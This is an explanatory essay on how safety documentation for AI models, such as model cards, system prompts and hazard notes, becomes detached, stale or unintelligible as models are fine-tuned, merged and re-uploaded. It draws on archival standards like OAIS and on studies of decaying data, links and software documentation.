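# Keeping safety documentation for AI models meaningful after staff and context are gone

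## What safety documentation for an AI model is and how it fails

Safety documentation describes what an AI model may do wrong and the evidence for it. For a language model, the main kinds are the model card, the system prompt, evaluation records and hazard notes. The people who build, test and deploy the model write most of it. Its readers often arrive later or work elsewhere, such as an engineer who inherits a product or a company building on a model it downloaded. They can't consult the people who wrote the documentation, and sometimes they have the model but no documentation.

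The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download and change. The largest public collection is on Hugging Face, a hosting site where each model has its own repository, a folder of files with a version history. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models there. One family starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and includes 146 further models over five generations, many made by outside developers. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation gets one that has been modified several times since whatever tests IBM ran on the original.

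### The four documents

A model card is a document published with a model that states its intended uses, training, test results and limitations. The developer writes it, mainly for people deciding whether the model suits their purpose. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by a group mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, introduced the idea. Commercial face-analysis systems failed far more often on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way to find this out before deploying one. To address this, the paper proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

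Mitchell and colleagues anticipated some of these problems in their proposal. They wanted a version number on every card so that readers could tie a known bug to the right version. One of their two sample cards covers a classifier of toxic comments. Its first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth did much better, so they concluded that each new release needs an updated card. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. Their other sample card, for a smile detector fine-tuned from a face-recognition model, mentions the original model in half a sentence and doesn't name it.

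On Hugging Face the card is the repository's README file, with a block of machine-readable metadata at the top. The site's current template dates from 2022, and Mitchell is one of its creators. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles: the developer, a "sociotechnic" (a lawyer, ethicist or similar) for bias and risks, and a project organiser who also acts as contact for updates. The fields for uses, out-of-scope use, risks and limitations, training data, test results and a contact address carry no "optional" mark. These do:

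- the base model, where the model derives from another one
- downstream use, such as further fine-tuning
- the societal impact assessment, which covers tests for things like child safety and violence
- training procedure and technical specifications
- the glossary, which defines terms and explains how the metrics work
- the names of the card's authors

A reader who wasn't there would want several of these more than almost anything else on the page. But the marks matter less than they seem to, because Hugging Face tells uploaders in *Building a model card* that they can publish a model without a card. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found a limitations entry for only 16.7% of about 97,900 models.

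A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Whoever runs the model as a product writes it, and often includes safety instructions. It may be stored in the product's code or as a default in the chat template, the file or metadata that formats a conversation for the model. Unlike the other three documents, it is part of the running system, so deleting a line changes what the model does. A maintainer reads it to decide which lines to keep, but the person who added a line doesn't have to record why.

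An evaluation record is a test result and what a reader needs to interpret it: the tasks, the settings, the model version, the grader and the transcripts. Testers inside or outside the company produce the record, which informs the decision to release a model or to trust it with a given job. The pieces tend to end up in different places. Scores can go into small files in the model's repository. The sample file in Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* contains the name of a benchmark and task, the score 76.1, a date and a link to the source. Most of the record has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a paper. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) found that only 5.6% of 2,214 papers on compact and derived language models linked directly to a Hugging Face repository.

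A hazard note states one known dangerous behaviour or defect and the conditions under which it appears. The tester or engineer who ran into the problem usually writes it. The note has no standard location and may be a paragraph under "limitations" in the model card, an entry in a bug tracker or a message to colleagues. People consult it to decide whether the model is fit for a particular setting and which safeguard must stay on. They can't act on a warning that leaves out the conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, found that safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", with no test protocol and no observed failure.

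Here, by contrast, is a hazard note somebody could act on. It is hypothetical, as is the model it describes.

> The model often gives an unsafe dose when a user asks in Portuguese how much of a medicine to take. It refers the user to a pharmacist instead when line 4 of the standard system prompt is in place. See run 31.

### How one model becomes another

A derivative model is made from another model's weights. That other model is its base model, or parent, and the derivative's chain of parents is its lineage. With nearly every method of making a derivative, the software copies what it needs to load and run the model, but a person has to copy the warnings.

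**Fine-tuning** means training a model further on new data, which produces a new set of weights. The person doing it can upload the result with one command, which, according to Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide, automatically adds the training settings and test results to the new model's card. They can upload the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads and often contains the chat template, the same way, but the original model's limitations are not carried over. For example, nobody filled in the rest of the card for *test_trainer*, a model uploaded by the user kyo14. The card describes a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on "an unknown dataset" and gives its accuracy to four decimal places, but the section "Intended uses & limitations" reads "More information needed". Someone would have to test which of GPT-2's known faults still apply and add them to the card by hand.

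**An adapter** adds a few trained parameters to a frozen base model, so the saved file can be tiny. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* gives the example of a 260-kilobyte adapter for a 420-megabyte model. Saving an adapter produces three files, which hold the extra weights, a configuration and a partly filled-in README. The configuration records the base model's name, which Hugging Face's software uses to fetch the base weights automatically when a user loads the adapter. The software doesn't need the base model's card or the adapter's own README, which the format's documentation describes as "not needed to load the model". The configuration also has a field for the exact revision of the base model, but it is empty in both of the documentation's examples. An adapter's maker therefore has to write down which version of the base model they tested on and tell users about the base model's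 hazards.

The maker can also merge the adapter permanently into the base weights. The result loads as an ordinary model, and nobody can separate the two parts again. An adapter has to carry the base model's name because the software needs it, but once the two are merged, that name, like the rest of the model's lineage, depends on a person remembering it.

**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, in the simplest case a weighted average. It needs no further training and can run on an ordinary processor. Arcee AI's merging toolkit, *mergekit*, generates a basic README that the user can edit, rewrite or publish as it stands. For mjm4dl's *merge_model_v1*, the generated part consists of the three parent models, the merge method and its settings. The uploader has to collect the parents' hazards and find out whether the merged model still has them. The uploader also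 needs to check the chat template. On mergekit's "auto" setting, the merged model gets the most common template among its parents, so a safety line that was in only one parent's default system prompt can drop out without anyone choosing to remove it.

**Quantisation** stores the weights with less numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A common format for the result is GGUF, which is designed to hold everything needed to load the model in a single file, according to ggml's specification, *gguf.md*. The README can therefore be left behind without anything breaking. The file does include the default chat template and any default system prompt, as the software project NobodyWho explains in *whats in a gguf*. It also has a free-text description field where an uploader could paste a hazard note. Hugging Face recommends putting quantised versions in a separate repository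 and documenting how their performance differs from the original's, but, as with the hazard note, a person has to do this.

**Distillation** trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so it is not strictly a derivative, but its behaviour may still come from the teacher. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this influence in any standard way. Unless the developer records it, later users cannot tell whether, for instance, a model inherited its way of refusing requests.

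**Re-uploading** means downloading a model and publishing it under another account. The weights are identical, so the copy has every hazard of the original. Someone who copies the whole folder also copies the card as it stood that day. But the Hub also lets people add files one at a time, so they can leave out the README, which contains the card.

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page, an uploader can name a model's parent in a metadata field called `base_model`. The Hub then links to the parent and labels the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised version. It has no label for distillation. The link is useful, but the parent's warnings remain on the parent's page, and the reader has to go there and judge which of them still hold.

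### Detachment, staleness and loss of intelligibility

Documentation can fail a later reader in three ways, and the dosage note is exposed to each of them.

Detachment is the failure in which documentation is no longer distributed with the model it describes. Suppose a third party quantises the model and publishes it as a single file, without its documentation. A developer downloads the file for a health app. If line 4 was part of the default template, the developer receives the line but not the note that explains it. The app needs its own system prompt, so the developer replaces the default with a friendlier one. Nothing in the file suggests that line 4 mattered more than the lines around it. Removing it brings back the hazard, and the developer never received a warning.

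Stale documentation is still attached to the model but no longer true of it. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes the model on clinical text and copies the whole card. The unsafe doses may have disappeared or spread to Spanish, or line 4 may have stopped preventing them, but the copied note still names line 4 as the safeguard. This could be worse than having no note, because a reader who trusts it has a reason not to test. Laufer and colleagues found that the language support uploaders declare drifts along model lineages from many languages towards English alone, so the people adapting the model may not test in Portuguese anyway.

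Loss of intelligibility needs no change to the model at all. The documentation is attached and true, but its readers cannot interpret it. Imagine the original company three years on, with the original weights and the note in its proper place. The "standard system prompt" was the one in use that spring, and there have been nine since. "Run 31" is an entry in a logging tool the company has stopped paying for. "Unsafe" meant above a limit that a doctor on the team had supplied over lunch. The new maintainer can see that something is wrong with Portuguese and medicine, and cannot tell which line to protect or how to check that it works. (Archivists call the missing material representation information.)

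These failures have two separate causes, people leaving the organisation and the model leaving it. When people leave, they take with them whatever they never wrote down, so intelligibility suffers first, and staleness follows if nobody takes over the updates. A company that serves its model only from its own computers is as exposed to this as any other. When the model leaves, the authors may all still be employed and reachable, but strangers copy and alter the weights without knowing there is anyone to ask. This typically causes detachment, along with staleness that the authors cannot fix because they do not know the altered model exists.

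These causes are worth separating because fixing one may not fix the other. If the company rewrote the dosage note in full, quoting line 4 and including the test questions, its future staff would be much better off, but the developer in Lisbon would still never see it. Sealing the original three sentences into the model file would get them to the developer, who still wouldn't know what run 31 was.

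## What archival theory says a record needs to stay understandable

Archivists faced the problem of records losing their context long before AI developers did. On a space mission, for example, the people who work on the early stages concentrate on the hardware. They may not think to save the design decisions and calibrations needed later to interpret the measurements, according to *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). NASA, the European Space Agency and nine other agencies agree on standards through this committee.

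The committee also wrote the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), one of the most widely used standards for digital archives. Its third edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), or ISO 14721:2025. OAIS defines concepts and duties, and each archive chooses its own software. The standard defines an archive as an organisation that has accepted responsibility for keeping information understandable to a particular group of readers.

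### From data to information

OAIS distinguishes data from information. A stored file is a data object. To interpret it and get information from it, a reader needs what OAIS calls representation information. CCSDS (2020), in its draft of the third edition, gives the example of a file containing a table of numbers. To read the numbers as places on the Earth, a person needs to know the character encoding, the file's layout, what the columns represent (latitude and longitude), and the unit (degrees). Some of this representation information describes structure, such as the layout, and some describes meaning, such as the unit. A third category, "other", includes things like software and written instructions.

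The dosage note's structure is not a problem, since anyone can open a text file, but later readers won't know what "unsafe", "run 31" and "the standard system prompt" mean. Nobody explained these phrases, probably because everyone on the team understood them. The CCSDS guide warns about this kind of knowledge and advises projects to write down whatever "everyone knows" in as much detail as they can. One of its examples is a software comment, "will run on Cray-like machines". The programmer may have meant that the machine must use double-precision numbers by default, but a reader who has never seen a Cray supercomputer has no way to guess that.

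Representation information is itself data, so it may need representation information of its own. Suppose the company stores a table of dose limits with the note. The table needs units and labels showing whether the limits are per dose or per day and whether they apply to children. If it uses a hospital's abbreviations, it also needs a key. This network of explanations could grow indefinitely, so an archive needs a rule for when to stop adding to it.

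### How much explanation is enough

How much explanation a record needs depends on its readers. An archive has to name its designated community, the group of potential readers who should be able to understand what it keeps, and work out that group's knowledge base, which is what they already know. An English text, for example, needs a dictionary and a grammar only if its readers don't know English, and these must be in a language they do know. The archive can stop adding explanations once the community can understand them using its knowledge base. It may also store more than this minimum for people who know less, which amounts to widening its designated community.

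How much an archive has to store therefore changes over time, even if the data object stays the same. An engineer today needs no explanation of "system prompt", but if developers start controlling models in some other way, the dosage note will eventually need to define the term. *OAIS version 3 draft updates* (Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which readers already know everything they need. The archive may then record only that these readers need no further explanation at this time, and add some later.

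An archive has succeeded when its holdings are "Independently Understandable". The CCSDS draft defines this as information complete enough for the designated community to understand it "without having to resort to special resources not widely available, including named individuals". By this standard, a note that ends "ask Ana, she ran the tests" fails, even if Ana still works there and answers quickly. A contact address on a model card is useful, but it doesn't replace an explanation.

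Earlier editions of OAIS gave archives no consistent way to check that they had met this standard. Giaretta and his seven co-authors, who all worked on the revision, report a feeling that "usability" needed a clearer and more testable meaning. The third edition therefore introduces the Preservation Objective, a specific aim that a reader can achieve with the stored information. It must be clear to anyone with the assumed knowledge, achievable now and in the future, and measurable, so that an archive can tell at any time whether it has been met.

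In one of the draft's examples, a member of the designated community uses a scientific dataset to calculate the density of electrons in the upper atmosphere, then compares the answer with one calculated earlier. If the two agree, the archive has evidence that the dataset is still understandable. The test only works if someone produced the earlier answer and stored it with the data, so an archive has to plan for it from the start.

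### The history around a record

A reader may understand every word of a document and still not know where it came from or whether somebody has altered it. OAIS therefore has archives keep five further kinds of information, together called preservation description information:

- **Provenance:** the object's origin, the changes people have made to it and who has had custody of it.
- **Context:** why someone created the object and how it relates to other objects.
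- **Reference:** one or more identifiers that pick it out, like the ISBN of a book.
- **Fixity:** a checksum or similar mechanism for detecting undocumented changes.
- **Access rights:** the terms on which people may use, copy and preserve it.

The third edition attaches all five to the data object alone. Before that, they applied to the data object and its representation information together, so an archive that rewrote an explanation for new readers strictly had to update all five as well. Giaretta and colleagues give this as a reason for the change. A company can now add a glossary to a hazard note later without updating the original text's checksum.

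Under the principle of provenance, which is much older than digital archives, archivists keep each creator's records together and separate from anyone else's, because part of a record's meaning comes from who made it and in the course of what work. *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022) defines a record as a document that someone creates or receives while carrying out an activity, then keeps to act on or consult later. This origin connects each record to all the others from the same activity, a relationship called the archival bond.

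On paper, a record's content, structure and form were hard to separate. Frontoni and colleagues point out that digital records have lost this protection. They are studying call data from emergency services such as 911, which typically includes phone numbers, coordinates and response times. The data usually leaves out the event that made people call, such as a storm or a pile-up, and the tacit knowledge of the call centre's staff. The researchers see a risk of misreading the data without that knowledge.

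Readers can misunderstand a hazard note in the same way when someone takes it out of its test series. Suppose the team asked the same dosage questions in thirty other languages in runs 1 to 30 and found nothing wrong. The fault in the dosage note is then peculiar to Portuguese. Now suppose runs 1 to 30 tested something else entirely, and the team tried Portuguese only because its first customer was in Brazil. The note would have the same wording, but its reader should now worry that the fault may also occur in Spanish, French and every other language.

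The later runs could matter just as much. Perhaps the team tried five other wordings of line 4 in runs 32 to 36, and all of them failed. A maintainer who knows this will leave the line alone, but one who has only the note may tidy up the phrasing, believing the safeguard is still in place.

### The dosage note, worked through

Applying OAIS to the dosage note starts with choosing a data object, here the note's three sentences. The designated community could be people who maintain or adapt a product built on this model, whether or not they work for the company. They read English, can run a language model and can edit its system prompt. They know no Portuguese or pharmacology and have never used the company's internal tools. The company has to store additional information to fill each of these gaps.

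| OAIS category | What to store with the note |
|---|---|
| Representation information | The full system prompt, with line 4 marked; the test questions in Portuguese and English; the model's answers, with translations; the dose limit for each medicine, with units and a published source; the rule for grading an answer as unsafe; the count behind "often" |
| Provenance | The names and roles of the tester and of the doctor who supplied the limits; the date; every later edit to the note |
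| Context | The exact version of the model; the reason for the tests; the other runs in the series, including those that found nothing |
| Reference | A permanent identifier for the note that does not depend on the logging tool |
| Fixity | A checksum of the note |
| Access rights | Permission for anyone who adapts the model to copy the note; any limits on publishing the test questions |

Most of these things existed on the day of the test, and saving them then would have mainly meant copying files. The grading rule and a published source for the doctor's limits would have taken some thought.

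A Preservation Objective for the note might read as follows (the figures are invented, like the note itself):

> With only this package and the original model, an engineer who has never worked for the company can run the 50 test questions on it, with and without line 4, and grade the answers within one working day. They should find more than 12 unsafe answers without line 4 and fewer than 4 with it. The original team found 22 without it and 0 with it.

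The thresholds are loose because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The company can test the objective with little effort by giving the package to a new employee and asking the original team not to help. If the new employee gets stuck, their first question will be about something the package lacks. Even if they succeed, the company would have to repeat the test from time to time, because later employees will know different things.

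The same test can also help identify outdated documentation. If the engineer fails on the original model, the problem is probably in the package. If the package has already passed on the original, and the hospital group's fine-tuned version then gives 15 unsafe answers with line 4 in place, the documentation is understandable but no longer true of that model.

All this assumes somebody can still run the original model. The CCSDS draft warns that working software is harder to preserve than information, so the package should include a written description of the test as well as the script. If the company has deleted the weights, an engineer can still regrade the stored answers and compare the counts. Regrading would show whether the grading rule is clear, but not whether line 4 works on the company's current model.

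### Does the model fit?

Nobody can foresee exactly who will read a document or what they will know, so an archive writes down its best description of the designated community and revises it as the readers change. The third edition calls this monitoring Preservation Watch, and it includes collecting reports on changes in the designated community and in technology. The readers of a hazard note are also easier to predict than those of a nuclear-waste site's records, who may live thousands of years from now.

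For AI models, it is harder to determine who will monitor what readers understand. A developer can find out what its own new staff don't understand, but it may never hear from a stranger in another country who has fine-tuned its model. Some readers may be AI agents, such as one assigned to shorten a system prompt, which OAIS would count among an archive's users as "client systems". Such an agent would have even less access than a new employee to the team's informal conversations.

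The CCSDS guide lists lack of budget and uncertainty about what to collect among the reasons projects leave too little information behind. Its main advice is to collect the information as the project goes, especially when one team hands over to another, because the first team usually knows things that the second doesn't. Giaretta and colleagues quote the revised standard's advice to include any representation information that an archive can gather when material arrives, since finding it again later will probably cost more. They give no figures for this. The advice is plainly right for the dosage note, because writing down the doctor's limit takes a minute, and the limit may be impossible to recover once the doctor has gone.

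The case for writing full packages is less convincing for a developer with several hundred hazard notes, most of which nobody will ever consult. The developer also does the work, while much of the benefit goes to people who downloaded the model for free. A sensible compromise would be to write full packages for the hazards that could seriously hurt someone and less complete ones for the rest.

The most serious objection concerns custody. OAIS describes an organisation that has taken on certain duties. Under the draft, an archive must:

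- negotiate with producers for suitable information;
- obtain enough control over it to preserve it;
- decide who the designated community is;
- make sure that this community can understand the information without the experts who produced it;
- follow documented policies that protect the information even if the archive closes, with no ad hoc deletions;
- supply copies that are traceable to the original, with evidence of their authenticity.

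Hugging Face, which doesn't even require a model card, has clearly not taken on the duty to make models understandable.

According to ISO, OAIS is also relevant to organisations that have never thought of themselves as archives and to those that hold information only temporarily. The producer and the archive can be the same organisation, so an AI company could act as the archive for its own models. Several organisations can also share the work, as long as one of them oversees the rest. A family of derivative models lacks this oversight. Nobody oversees the 146 descendants of Granite 3.1, and IBM has no authority to tell their makers what to document.

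Incomplete copies are also riskier when a record has no custodian. OAIS lets an archive hand over a data object with only some of its explanations, or with none. This is usually harmless, because the archive still holds the full package and the reader can come back for the rest. On a model hub, someone may compress the incomplete copy and publish it, and other people may build on that version. The people who use those later versions have no archive to go back to, or don't know that one exists.

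OAIS also doesn't fully fit fine-tuned models, because it is mainly about objects that stay the same while their readers change. Even when an archive converts a file to a new format, it tries to keep the content intact, whereas people fine-tune a model to change what it does. OAIS can explain why the hospital group's engineers don't understand "run 31", but it is much less useful for judging whether the dosage note is still true of their model.

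Quantisation is a closer fit, because the person doing it usually wants the behaviour to stay the same. For conversions that an archive can't reliably undo, OAIS uses the term Transformational Information Property for a property that has to survive the conversion, such as the number of significant figures in a table or the line numbering of a legal document. Preserving it is necessary but does not prove that everything else survived. Someone who quantises the dosage model could treat the rate of unsafe answers with line 4 as such a property, and measure it before and after.

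### What archivists have written about AI

The largest archival project on AI is InterPARES Trust AI, an international research partnership that runs from 2021 to 2026 and is led by Luciana Duranti of the University of British Columbia. Its goal, according to Duranti (2025) in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, is to use AI to keep trustworthy public records available and accessible. Project members Frontoni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that about forty studies were under way. In one, researchers train neural networks to locate the text on scanned parchments and recognise the notary's sign. Another aim of the project is for archival principles to inform the development of responsible AI, but none of the four objectives in Frontoni and colleagues' paper is to preserve AI models themselves.

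The project's most useful idea for safety documentation is paradata, which InterPARES defines as information about the procedures and tools that people use to create and process information, and about the people who carry out those procedures. *Positioning Paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) explains that archivists felt the need for it because they are used to documenting what people do, and AI tools often work in ways that nobody can observe directly. The term came from fields such as social science, where researchers document how they collected their data as well as the data itself. Paradata applies to work without AI too, though *Archivist in the machine* (2023) is mainly about using it to explain what AI does in archives.

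Paradata largely overlaps with provenance in OAIS but puts more weight on method. For run 31, it would include the tool that sent the questions and how the team chose them. If another language model graded the answers, it would also include that model's name, version and instructions. Without these details, a later reader would know that someone or something judged 22 answers unsafe, but not how far to trust that judgement.

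Feliciati and Duranti (2025), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence in archives*, want archivists to keep documenting who uses an AI tool, why, how and with what results, for as long as the tool is in use. Safety testers need to keep similar records when a test series goes on for months. If the team replaced its grading model between run 31 and run 45, a fall in unsafe answers could mean that line 4 had improved or that the new grader was more lenient. A later reader would know to check only if the team had recorded the switch.

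## Measured decay of research data, web links and software documentation

OAIS advises archives to collect explanations early but gives no rate for their loss. Researchers have measured loss rates for some similar records, including scientists' datasets, web pages and software manuals, and for the knowledge programmers take with them when they leave.

*Nongeospatial Metadata for the Ecological Sciences* (Michener, Brunt and colleagues, 1997) contains the best-known picture of this decay, an illustrative curve of how much information remains in an ecological dataset and its documentation over time. Specific details go first, when the scientists forget them or abandon their paper notes, and general details follow. Later labels on the curve, which Michener (2005) reprinted, include "Retirement or career change" and "Death". A dashed line represents accidents, which can destroy the remaining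 information at any time. The caption calls the curve an example. Its vertical axis has no units and there are no data points behind it, so a company can't use it to estimate how many years it has to write things down.

Michener and colleagues had a real case in mind. In a large study of American grasslands, investigators wrote their observations on paper forms, and typists copied the numbers onto punched cards but usually left out the comments. The laboratory later lost some of the data each time it moved them to a new kind of magnetic tape. After considerable effort, it saved most of the numbers from one site, but by then critical documentation was missing and many of the original investigators could no longer fill the gaps. The cards worked without the comments, and a hazard note can be lost in much the same way when someone converts a model to a new format.

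### Data that authors kept themselves

Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013), in *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, measured part of the decay that Michener and colleagues had drawn. Vines and colleagues chose 516 papers published between 1991 and 2011 that had body measurements of plants or animals and used the same statistical method, so that older and newer papers would involve similar data. They left out the few papers whose data was already public. In April 2013 they emailed the authors to ask for the data, and sent a reminder three weeks later.

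| Outcome | Papers from 1991, 1993 and 1995 (97) | Papers from 2011 (80) |
|---|---|---|
| No working email address | 35% | 16% |
| No reply | 30% | 36% |
| Reply that didn't give the status of the data | 5% | 10% |
| Data lost or on obsolete media | 19% | 0% |
| Data exists, author won't share it | 3% | 9% |
| Data received | 8% | 29% |

Researchers who requested the data behind published papers received it for fewer than a third of the papers from 2011, although every 2011 author who reported the status of the data still had it. Most requests got no answer. About half of the authors with a working address replied, regardless of the paper's age. People who rely on the contact field of a model card may also get no reply, even when the information still exists.

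The odds of finding a working address fell by 7% for each year since publication. Among authors who gave the status of their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% a year. Some had lost it when a computer was stolen. Others thought it might be in their parents' attic, or had it on a floppy disk they had no drive to read. The researchers admit that they might have recovered more of this data if they had given authors a better reason to spend days looking for it.

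A 17% fall in the odds is smaller than it sounds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Among the papers from 2009 and 2011 whose authors gave the status, 48 datasets still existed and 5 did not. The odds were therefore 48/5, or 9.6, and the probability was 48/53, or 91%. Each further year multiplies the odds by 0.83, so ten years later:

> odds = 9.6 × 0.83¹⁰ = 9.6 × 0.155 ≈ 1.49
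>
> probability = 1.49 / (1 + 1.49) ≈ 60%

Mistakenly taking 17% off the probability each year would give 14%. The estimate is also rough, because the study's 95% confidence interval for the yearly multiplier, 0.79 to 0.90, gives a range of 48% to 77%. The actual figure for papers ten years older, from 1999 and 2001, was 14 out of 19, or 74%, but this counts only papers whose authors gave an answer. Vines and colleagues could confirm surviving data for 17% of all 83 papers from those two years.

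The closest equivalent in AI is the unpublished part of an evaluation record, such as transcripts or grader instructions. These often exist only on somebody's drive, as the biologists' data did. The decay rate may not apply to AI, because a company can have better backups than a biologist, or a policy of deleting old files. The rate also doesn't measure whether a stranger could have interpreted the data, since a dataset counted as surviving if its author reported having it.

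### Links that fail or lead somewhere else

A short hazard note usually depends on something longer stored elsewhere, as the dosage note depends on run 31. The connection is often a web link. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took nearly a million pages that a web archive had saved between 2013 and 2023, and checked in autumn 2023 whether they were still online. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, along with 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those saved earlier in 2023. These figures are conservative, because they counted a page as gone only if its site no longer existed or the server returned one of nine definite error codes. A page whose content had completely changed still counted as available.

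In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) tested both the availability and the content of a narrower set of pages. On 3 August 2026 they tried to download 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs from an archive of German academic websites. Only 19% of the web pages from February 2013 were still available, compared with 75% of those from June 2025, about fourteen months before the test. The true loss is somewhat smaller, because some sites now forbid automated downloads but still let people read the pages.

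Across all years, Idahl and colleagues could download 36% of the web pages, and only about a quarter of those still had nearly the same text as the archived versions. PDFs were more stable, with 56% of the downloaded files identical to the archived ones. A reader who follows a link from a hazard note to an ordinary web page may therefore find a later version of the test results, with nothing to show that the numbers have changed. Linking to a fixed revision of a file avoids this for as long as the host keeps that revision.

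Automated link checkers miss some of these failures. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) reports that 11.8% of the web addresses cited in a collection of answers from 2023 were dead, according to the servers' codes. The figure rose to 16.0% when it included pages that returned a success code but contained an error message, a substitute page or a placeholder for an unused domain. Links to people's homepages have the same problem. *A Large-Scale Measurement of Email Address Presentation on Computer Science Scholars' Homepages* (2026) found that 26.0% of the homepages that still respond redirect the visitor, and 36.1% of those redirects no longer lead to a page about the scholar.

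Programmers also leave links in their code to explain why it is written the way it is. Hata, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments*, found that almost 10% of these links were dead and that developers rarely updated them. Decay was much worse in commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each change. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) found that 70% of distinct links had decayed. The most common addresses among the decayed links belonged to Subversion, an older system for storing versions of code. A reference to "Run 31" is likely to stop working too once the company changes its logging tool.

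### Documentation of code that no longer exists

Unlike a dead link, outdated software documentation produces no error message, so someone has to look for the mismatches. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) describes a program that automates part of this search. The program collects the names of functions, variables and other code elements from a project's README and wiki. It counts how often each name occurred in the code when the document was last edited, then counts again in the current code. If the count has fallen to zero and the document still contains the name, the program treats the reference as outdated.

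In one of Google's projects, for example, a developer renamed a setting in June 2018, but the installation guide kept the old name. When the researchers reported this, the maintainer deleted the guide.

The researchers ran the program on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of the 918 where it found something to check, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference, and these references had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. Only 3.9% of individual references were outdated, but of 800 projects whose full history the researchers could analyse, 82.3% had contained an outdated reference at some point. Only 5.4% of Google's own projects had one at the time of the analysis, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the projects' smaller size, and 29.7% had contained one at some point.

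Some of these are false alarms. The researchers sent reports to 15 Google projects, of which four agreed, four replied that the documentation was correct and seven hadn't answered. In one of the disputed cases, the name had disappeared from the code but users still needed the instruction. The method also can't detect a false statement about code that still exists.

That blind spot is much larger for AI models. A similar program could check whether the text of line 4 is still in the system prompt. It couldn't detect whether line 4 still prevents unsafe doses after the hospital group's fine-tuning, because that failure would leave the text unchanged. Model cards mostly need to warn about behaviour, and statements about behaviour can only be checked by running the model. So the 28.9% figure is useful as evidence of how long a visible error can go uncorrected in projects with thousands of users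 and a public place to complain, but not as an estimate of how many model cards are stale.

Part of the reason is probably that the person who renames a setting knows at that moment what has changed, but may not think to update the guide. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023), in *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, therefore turned their method into a tool that scans the documentation whenever a developer proposes a code change.

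### What leaves with the developers

The "truck factor" of a software project is the smallest number of developers whose loss, for example if a truck hit them, would put it in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. Their algorithm identifies each file's main authors from who created it and who changed it most, then finds the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of the projects that group was one person, and in another 25% it was two.

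All the key developers had left 315 of the projects, or 16%. New developers took over 128 of these (41%), usually a single person and usually within a year. About half of those who answered a survey said they took over because they were using the software themselves. Several had trouble getting permission to change the project's files because the people who could grant it were gone. An outsider who discovers a new hazard in an abandoned model has the same difficulty updating its model card, which belongs to whoever controls the account.

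Less popular projects do worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many small ones, and found that 90% had lost their whole core team at least once and only 27% of those recovered. The two studies' results may differ partly because they define leaving differently. Avelino and colleagues count developers as gone only if someone else was still changing the code at least a year later, which excludes projects where all work stopped at once. Nourry and colleagues mention no such condition. Many derivative models are one person's work, so 27% is probably the better estimate for them, though their actual recovery rate may be lower.

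The truck factor treats the loss as all or nothing. Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, measured it file by file in Google's Chrome browser and in a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They called a file abandoned once people who had left accounted for at least 90% of its lines. In the Avaya project, 209 files became abandoned in an average quarter. The average for the worst 5% of quarters was 797, a figure they extrapolated from only eight quarters of data. Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the study on eight open-source projects and found that losses in the worst quarters were between 1.9 and 11.4 times the average. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. A company that plans its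 handovers around average turnover won't be ready if half its safety team resigns in one quarter.

This work also offers some reassurance. When Rigby and colleagues simulated the departure of randomly chosen developers, they predicted larger losses than the projects had suffered, possibly because the people most involved are less likely to leave. Experienced colleagues also tend to take over the files left behind. Wilson's 2021 review, *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, quotes the study's finding that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience. A hazard note may benefit from this inside a company, but once strangers have adapted the model, there are no experienced colleagues to take over.

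These studies measure knowledge crudely, by assuming that only the last person to change a line understands it. Nassif and Robillard also left documentation folders out of their analysis, so a file can count as lost even if it has an excellent manual. Reviewers learn the code too. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) reports that 79% of files are at risk from turnover if only their authors count as knowing them, and fewer if reviewers are included. A company could get some of the same protection by having a second person review each hazard note.

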